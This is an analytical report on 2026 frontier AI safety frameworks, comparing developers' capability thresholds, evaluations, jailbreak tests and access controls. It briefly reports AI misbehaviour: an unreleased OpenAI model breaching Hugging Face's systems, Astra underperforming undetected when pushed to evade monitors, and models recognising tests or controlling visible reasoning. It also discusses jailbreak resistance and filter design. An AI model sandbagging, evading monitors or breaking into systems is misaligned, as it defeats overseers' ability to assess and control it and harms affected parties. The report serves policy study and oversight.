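OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called the plan a rewrite. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, appeared close to the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity.

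OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes the company had already made to its practices. It required stronger isolation for research systems that run code written by a model, and cut more of them off from the internet. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

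These measures apply earlier than most of those in the 2025 framework, which, except at the Critical level, concentrates on the period before release. A model that can break into computers may cause harm while its developer is still testing it, so a check just before release comes too late. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It also introduced a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

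As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have updated the April 2025 version of its framework, so the three categories, two levels, five tests and decision-makers appear unchanged.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, and it did pause some training and describe its new safeguards publicly. But it described them in announcements about one model, so outsiders still have no general standard for Critical models against which to check the next decision.

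### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. OpenAI does not make this distinction. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

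Anthropic's plans for guarding against known biological and chemical weapons are close to what it recommends for the industry. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters, access controls and attempts by testers to get past them. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it.

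The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it commits to is wider for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even its own staff, up to the chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security that could withstand the strongest plausible attackers, including top-tier states that are not bound by a credible safety regime. Anthropic plans substantial work of its own, such as ambitious security projects and logs of all critical AI development, but does not promise to reach that standard before going further.

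Anthropic and OpenAI also define this threshold differently, and a developer could pass Anthropic's well before OpenAI's. OpenAI's Critical level is reached when a superhuman research agent appears or when progress runs at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is reached when the rate of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, or when a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Progress at double that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

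Two other thresholds cover new biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that could sabotage important work. None of the four specifically covers cyberattacks, whereas cybersecurity was the first category in which OpenAI classed a model as Critical. Comparing only the companies' overall strictness would miss differences like this.

Anthropic has also introduced Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether it thinks their benefits justify that risk. Its Frontier Safety Roadmaps set out goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress.

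### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches these levels, and has added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025). Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's has thresholds for harmful manipulation, so a developer evidently can track that risk even though it is hard to measure.

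The independent analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's new levels and stronger security standard. It finds the new governance section thin and criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

The table compares the three frameworks.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
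|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Known and new biological and chemical weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; misaligned AI and automated AI research |
| Threshold names | High and Critical | A description of each capability, without numbered levels | Critical Capability Levels, and Tracked Capability Levels in some domains |
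| What a threshold triggers | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Anthropic's own planned measures, and a stronger recommendation for the industry | Plans to reduce the severe risks |
| Who can grant an exception | The chief executive or a delegate can accept the risk; the board can reverse the decision | Anthropic needs no exception to depart from recommendations it has not promised to follow alone | Internal decision-makers, with limited outside accountability |

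The twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 also include those of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Their 2025 versions overlap with the three above but differ in emphasis. Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and calls for the company to stop developing a model that reaches the framework's critical level. Microsoft and Amazon both track cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft also tracks advanced autonomy, and Amazon also tracks automated AI research.

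xAI organises its framework around malicious use and loss of control, and its August 2025 version is unusual in setting numerical limits. One requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests in testing. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase such as "meaningful assistance", but the result depends heavily on which requests the company chooses. A model could refuse 96 obvious requests out of 100 and still answer the four that matter most.

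### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The argument for this clause is that safeguards prevent less harm when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If OpenAI's safeguards turn away 95 would-be attackers and all 95 switch to an equally capable rival, the safeguards have achieved almost nothing and still inconvenience honest users. If only 60 switch, the safeguards have stopped 35 people. Some attackers may not know about the rival's model, may be unable to get access, or may find it less useful. The framework leaves OpenAI to estimate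 how many would switch, although the company benefits from a high estimate.

The promise to remain "more protective" than the rival also allows a developer to weaken its safeguards considerably. If the rival stops half of all dangerous requests, a developer could go from stopping 95% to stopping 60% and still keep the promise. The requirement not to raise overall risk should prevent such a fall, so the clause is only as reliable as the evidence that overall risk will not rise.

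Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to announce a formal reduction in its requirements, but outsiders could find it much harder to notice a more lenient judgement on a single model.

Anthropic's policy starts with plans that do not depend on what rivals do. It also commits the company to following stronger industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This avoids a public promise that Anthropic might later abandon under pressure, but the stronger commitments may never take effect, because each developer could wait for the others.

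### Promises that became weaker or stronger

Anthropic made the largest retreat from an earlier promise. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still required the company to have the next set of safeguards before deploying a model that needed them.

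In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that approach with the division between company plans and industry recommendations. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. That freedom is useful, but any company has it without a policy, and it gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

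Other revisions were smaller. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect members of Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

OpenAI's 2025 revision was also mixed. It made self-improvement a separate tracked category and introduced written reports on whether safeguards work. It also added the clause about rivals, removed persuasion from the tracked categories and gave less priority to safety drills, which OpenAI said continuous testing would replace. One permission to relax safeguards could matter more than several new reports, so a count of the changes would not show whether the framework became stronger overall.

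Google DeepMind's latest changes, in version 3.1, mostly add to its framework. According to the independent analysis, this was the only update without a press release. To tell whether a promise has changed, readers need dated old versions and marked-up comparisons, such as those Anthropic provides for most of its revisions.

### How much flexibility is reasonable?

Developers have good reasons to revise these documents. They wrote the first ones with little experience of the tests, and some of the details worked badly. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late because its staff were improving the tests. The delay technically broke the policy but probably produced better evidence. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

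Unconditional promises can also have bad effects outside the company. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers and staff, the public may be no safer. This is Anthropic's strongest argument for its 2026 rewrite. Its strength depends on whether rivals would continue, how far behind they are, and whether a pause might persuade governments or other companies to act. Nobody can settle those questions in advance, and a developer that wants to continue has an incentive to assume answers that justify doing so.

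The argument against flexible commitments is that developers can weaken them when people most need the protection. Promising to stop development is easy while a developer's models are far from the threshold. Keeping the promise is harder once a model reaches it, because the company has by then spent heavily on training and competitors are close behind. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of these frameworks, but a condition that the developer can change by itself is closer to a statement of intent than a guarantee.

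A developer should be able to replace a poor test at any time, provided it explains why, but weakening the safeguards that a test result triggers should be much harder, especially once the developer knows the result. For example, the developer could publish such a change and let outside reviewers comment on it before testing the next model. Some laws now require developers to publish a framework, which makes silent changes harder, but a developer can comply and still promise very little.

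## How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

A developer's staff decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by judging whether its test results match a written description of a dangerous ability. No test score is enough by itself. For biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly acted as a precaution, without showing that a model could do what the threshold describes. For cyberattacks, OpenAI had stronger evidence because its model had produced working attacks in tests.

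### Present, absent or impossible to rule out

A developer can show that a model has a capability by getting it to perform the task. One clear success may be enough if nobody gave the model crucial help and the answer was not in its training data.

Showing that a model lacks a capability takes much more evidence than showing that it has one. A failure may mean only that the testers chose poor tools or stopped too early. Even a long run of failures leaves some doubt, because a model that succeeds 14% of the time will fail 20 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Twenty failures therefore cannot rule out a success rate that would be very useful to a patient attacker.

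When a developer can show neither that a model has a dangerous capability nor that it lacks it, the developer may act as if the model has it. Companies signal this with phrases such as "cannot rule out" or "treat as". The safeguards may be the same as if the model had been shown to cross the threshold, but the decision is not evidence that the model is dangerous. News reports that a model "reached" a threshold often leave out this distinction.

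Developers can more easily prove that a model can carry out cyberattacks than that it can help someone build a biological weapon. A tester can let a model attack a copy of a real program on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works. No responsible developer can ask people to build a biological weapon, so developers rely on knowledge tests, expert ratings, harmless substitute tasks and occasional trials with novices.

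| Date | Model | Ability in question | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Help with biological weapons | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Help for novices with known biological or chemical threats | Treated as present |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Replacing rare experts in developing new weapons | Judged absent, with less certainty than before |
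| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical cyber capability | Could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical cyber capability | Judged present |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Help for novices with known biological or chemical weapons | Treated as present |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Replacing rare experts in developing new weapons | Judged absent |

### The biological precautions of 2025

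Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. It also describes virology tests and red-teaming, in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help to reach AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on the scale of risks and safeguards it used at the time. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

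OpenAI took a similar step in the summer of 2025. In June it announced stronger safeguards and more testing because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user. OpenAI decided to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

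A developer that adds such safeguards early can remove them later if they prove unnecessary, but it has less reason to find out whether they were needed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the company may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. This frees staff for harder questions, but the public may never learn whether the models of 2025 had the ability that the safeguards were for.

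Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 in November 2025, which Mowshowitz called "a non-trivial decision" in *Claude Opus 4.5*, and the company was already preparing for ASL-4. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz supported the release of the next model in February 2026 but warned that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for later models.

Anthropic introduced a new policy that month that put less emphasis on whether tests could rule a capability in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, an independent summary of the first evaluations under that policy. Those evaluations covered Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. An overall judgement makes sense when no single test gives a clear answer, but it is also harder for an outsider to prove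 wrong.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and known weapons

Anthropic calls its lower biological and chemical threshold CB-1. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 records that the company decided in September 2026 to treat the model as having this ability. Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July. Its main argument was that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company had assessed three weeks earlier.

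Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology exercises, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. It did much worse on an evaluation related to DNA screening, falling well short of the result that Anthropic had defined as a low level of concern. Anthropic plans to drop that evaluation because it doubts that the scores predict whether a model's designs would work.

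Anthropic states its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 more confidently in the card's summary than in the detailed discussion. In the summary, it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed discussion, it says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and it concludes from the automated tests only that Mythos 5.1 may pass it. The detailed version is better to quote because it reflects what the tests can support.

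Anthropic's work with experts helps explain the uncertainty. Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans, made scaling errors and presented guesses as figures. It readily revised its plans when challenged, but users who did not know what to challenge, the novices described in CB-1, tended to carry the errors forward. Many beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial also could not tell when a model had recommended the wrong materials. High scores on expert questions may therefore overstate how much a novice would gain.

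### Claude Mythos 5.2 and new weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The model would have to fill that role throughout the project, from design to use.

Anthropic adopted this wording in version 3.3 of its policy, in 2026. The earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the two versions could lead to different decisions. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced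 threat actors". A model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best expert, so Mythos 5 might have crossed a threshold that required only substantial help.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0. This disagreement suggests that the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. No expert in these exercises has given any model a 4.

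Anthropic also had five teams plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease in 16 hours. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models. The two teams with relevant specialists scored slightly higher overall than the three without, but the graders could not reliably tell specialist work from generalist work, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. These results are the strongest evidence that the model was approaching CB-2, because they suggest that AI can make up for much of a missing specialist's knowledge, at least in planning.

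Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company still applied the expanded biological safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in November about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the following results from the system card. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16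 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still misjudged how new its ideas were and which technical details mattered.

If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimates imply that Mythos 5.2 made the work about seven times as fast, and Opus 5.5 about four times. These are rough guesses, because nobody timed a team doing the same work without AI. They also measure speed, while CB-2 depends on whether the work is good enough to replace a leading specialist's. The low feasibility scores are therefore stronger evidence for Anthropic's decision than the time estimates are against it.

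Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but reasonably wants Anthropic to explain what higher score would have changed it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have acted at 5, at 8 or not on this measure at all, although 3 out of 10 sounds far from the threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the size of the cyber jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US think tank CSIS. Anthropic considered these abilities dangerous enough to restrict who could use the model. But its current Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold specifically for cyberattacks, so Anthropic's findings are not equivalent to formally crossing a threshold under OpenAI's framework.

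Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

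Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so a jump is fairly certain, though its size is unclear. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

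The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret because increased spending may explain some or all of the rise. After Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If the number of flaws found grew in proportion to spending, spending 3.6 times as much on an older model would produce the same rise as in May.

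Epoch AI also found signs that earlier models were already good at this work. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier if the tester has already pointed the model to the right code, but that problem does not affect the evidence from curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

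Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws probably comes from fewer false alarms and better judgements of which flaws are serious. Those improvements could matter a lot because people have to check each report before fixing anything. To measure the gain properly, researchers would need to give an old and a new model the same budget and the same unfamiliar software.

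### How OpenAI came to call Astra Critical

OpenAI tested its unreleased model Astra over several days in early August 2026. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI called the evaluations preliminary but immediately tightened security around the model, as it had done for biology the year before.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, unaided, find flaws in many hardened critical systems and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general goal. ("Hardened" means that someone has added protections against attack.)

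Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that were not part of the test.

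OpenAI also asked experts to assess Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the model could not have learned the flaws from published material.

The published evidence shows that Astra produced serious attacks, but not that it met every part of the definition. OpenAI described success against two kinds of hardened system, while the first condition requires "many", and it did not explain how much the experts guided the model. It also did not state which of the two conditions Astra had met, though its plain-language summary closely follows the first. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have inferred that a model able to break into a browser and an operating system could break into many other systems,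 and either would justify caution.

OpenAI's published benchmark results also show what the model can do with the access that OpenAI gives approved defenders. An ordinary user would get less help from the model. This affects the residual risk but not whether the model crosses the threshold, because thresholds concern what a model can do before safeguards.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI could measure the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 only after researchers released harder benchmarks. Both models had scored near the top of the same earlier benchmarks, which is partly why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5.

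Saturation is a particular problem for a developer that wants to rule out a danger. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, but once a model passes, the developer needs a harder test to learn more. Mythos 5.1 scored well above the expert baseline on virology questions, so its developer can no longer use them to rule out that the model could help build a weapon, though the scores do not prove that it could.

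Anthropic had the same problem when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign. A version without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they would also have applied to a test that the model had only just passed, so a developer should settle them before it sees the score.

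Changing a test makes models harder to compare. Anthropic updated the software for its Virology Capabilities Test in 2026. With the old software, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Because the update reversed their order, a difference of a few hundredths is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous.

### Models that suspect a test

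Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that does so might behave more cautiously than usual or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This does not show that Astra chose to underperform in the tests used to decide whether it had crossed a threshold.

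Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 during internal use. But Anthropic rated the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling the content of its visible reasoning, which monitors read for signs of deception. One limitation of Anthropic's analysis of misaligned behaviour, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

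A model that refuses to answer can score below its actual ability, even if it isn't trying to deceive. Anthropic therefore runs many of its biological tests on a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks, but Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, casts much more doubt on findings that a model lacks a capability than on findings that it has one. A model cannot fake a working attack, so the possibility that Astra knew it was being tested casts little doubt on OpenAI's finding that it could break into hardened systems. Test awareness is a bigger problem for Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 cannot replace a leading weapons scientist, and for its statement that it sees "no indication"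 that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities.

### Short tests of early versions

Developers often have only weeks to test a model before its planned release. OpenAI released Astra and published its safety overview of the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after first announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability. Outside testers may have even less time. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and called its evaluation preliminary.

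A short test is more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them. Users can spend months learning to get more out of a model, while the teams in Anthropic's planning exercises had 16 hours.

Testers may also receive an early version of the model. METR (2026) based its summary for Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and on observations from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. An early snapshot may differ little from the released model if training was almost complete, but the difference can be large. The early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that Anthropic gave to outside organisations was much stronger. Anthropic also used an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for its expert exercises, though it described that snapshot as representative.

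### A developer grading its own product

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, and it decides what the results mean. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay a release and put off customers, so the company has a financial reason to prefer the opposite conclusion. This could bias even honest staff, who may ask for more proof of danger than of safety when the evidence is ambiguous.

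A company can also benefit from exaggerating a danger, because a model that sounds too powerful to release attracts attention. The record of 2026 does not clearly show whether developers tend to exaggerate or understate danger. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and then announced that the model was Critical, which is hard to explain as an attempt by the company to avoid its own rules. Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview held up well for exploit development but less clearly for finding flaws.

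Outside checks have so far been partial. METR's evaluations of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 examined the models' ability to do AI research, not biology or cyberattacks. METR states that its work on Opus 5.5 "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic did not pay for either evaluation, but it could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text.

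Even a numerical threshold can leave much room for judgement, as a dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows. The threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress that the company can attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. Because the estimate is so uncertain and so close to 2, the answer depends on whether Anthropic has to prove that the threshold has not been crossed or its critics have to prove that it has.

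### Would these tests catch a sudden jump?

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's method usually produces good decisions but calls the final judgement a matter of "vibes". Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and the company decides that the improvement is not yet enough to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that someone will one day find a way around the weaknesses that hold the models back, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

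The worry is plausible because Anthropic's case on new weapons depends on a short list of weaknesses in the model, such as poor judgement and a lack of new ideas. If the model already has the knowledge, fixing one or two of those weaknesses could matter more than several earlier improvements combined. The fix might not require a new model, since a user could pair the existing one with better software or with an expert who catches its mistakes, and tests done before release would miss that.

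Anthropic has partly allowed for this by applying its expanded biological safeguards to models that it believes are still below CB-2. If the company is one model late in recognising that the threshold has been crossed, those safeguards will already be in place. This precaution only helps if the safeguards are strong enough for a model above the threshold, which Anthropic would have to test separately.

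## Limits on who may use a model and for what

A developer can still release a model it considers dangerous by blocking the most dangerous uses for ordinary customers and giving fuller access only to people it has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026. Their safeguards have become harder to get past but also interrupt legitimate work. According to early figures from Anthropic's programme for defenders, people found software flaws much faster than they fixed them.

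### A request's path through the safeguards

A security tester working for a program's owner and a criminal could use exactly the same words to ask a model to find a flaw in the program and write code that exploits it. Developers therefore combine safeguards that examine the request with others that examine the user.

Developers first limit use by training models to refuse dangerous requests. This stops people who state a harmful purpose openly but may fail against someone who disguises it. A model can also refuse an honest user whose question sounds suspicious. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk, so two customers may get different answers to the same question.

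Classifiers, which this section also calls filters, are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. An input filter can stop the model from answering, and an output filter can catch a dangerous answer to a request that looked harmless. Filters make mistakes because harmless and harmful work often use the same vocabulary and methods.

When a filter blocks a request, the developer can send it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic introduced this with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. If the filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. The filters also covered distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

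When a request is routed to the older model, a legitimate user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 with its filters performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests of cyber skills. Routing therefore removes most of the extra help an attacker would get from the new model in those subjects, but not the help the older model already provides.

Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, for example when an attacker splits a project into harmless-looking pieces. To detect it, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and similarly capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The company promises not to train models on this data, to log each time an employee views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers with confidential material still give up some privacy, even if they never trigger a filter.

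Identity checks let a developer relax its filters for people with a good reason to do sensitive work. They keep anonymous attackers away from the less restricted model, but they cannot reveal what a qualified person intends. Anyone who steals a vetted user's login also gets that user's access. Honest applicants must fill in forms and wait, and a researcher without an employer may struggle to prove a legitimate purpose.

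If these measures detect misuse, the developer can ban the account. Anthropic uses automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its rules. A ban may come too late to prevent harm, and it does not always keep the user out. The developer can also report the user to the police, who can pursue the person behind the account, but a report requires stronger evidence than a ban, and a mistaken one could put an innocent researcher under investigation.

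### How well the safeguards resist attack

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI chose the test requests, so Astra could fail more often against a new kind of attack.

Anthropic measured how much effort outsiders needed to defeat Fable 5's filters. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Participants in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to find weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The institute's result is probably more informative than the bounty's, because a few skilled testers may find what many others miss.

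In another test, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful cyber requests, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none. Anthropic still thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

Within a week of Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Evidently, 1,000 hours of testing did not show that Fable 5 was safe from serious jailbreaks.

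A filter that stops 99% of attempts is not enough on its own against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But 100 blocked requests from one account would be easy to notice, which is why filters work better alongside account monitoring.

OpenAI's percentages and Anthropic's testing hours measure different things, so they do not show which company has the stronger safeguards. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

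### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public could use a model with similar abilities. It admitted a group of launch partners and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The partners agreed to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the industry. The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

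Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

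These results show that the model was useful, but some of the gain may have come from extra searching, which Anthropic subsidised with credits.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

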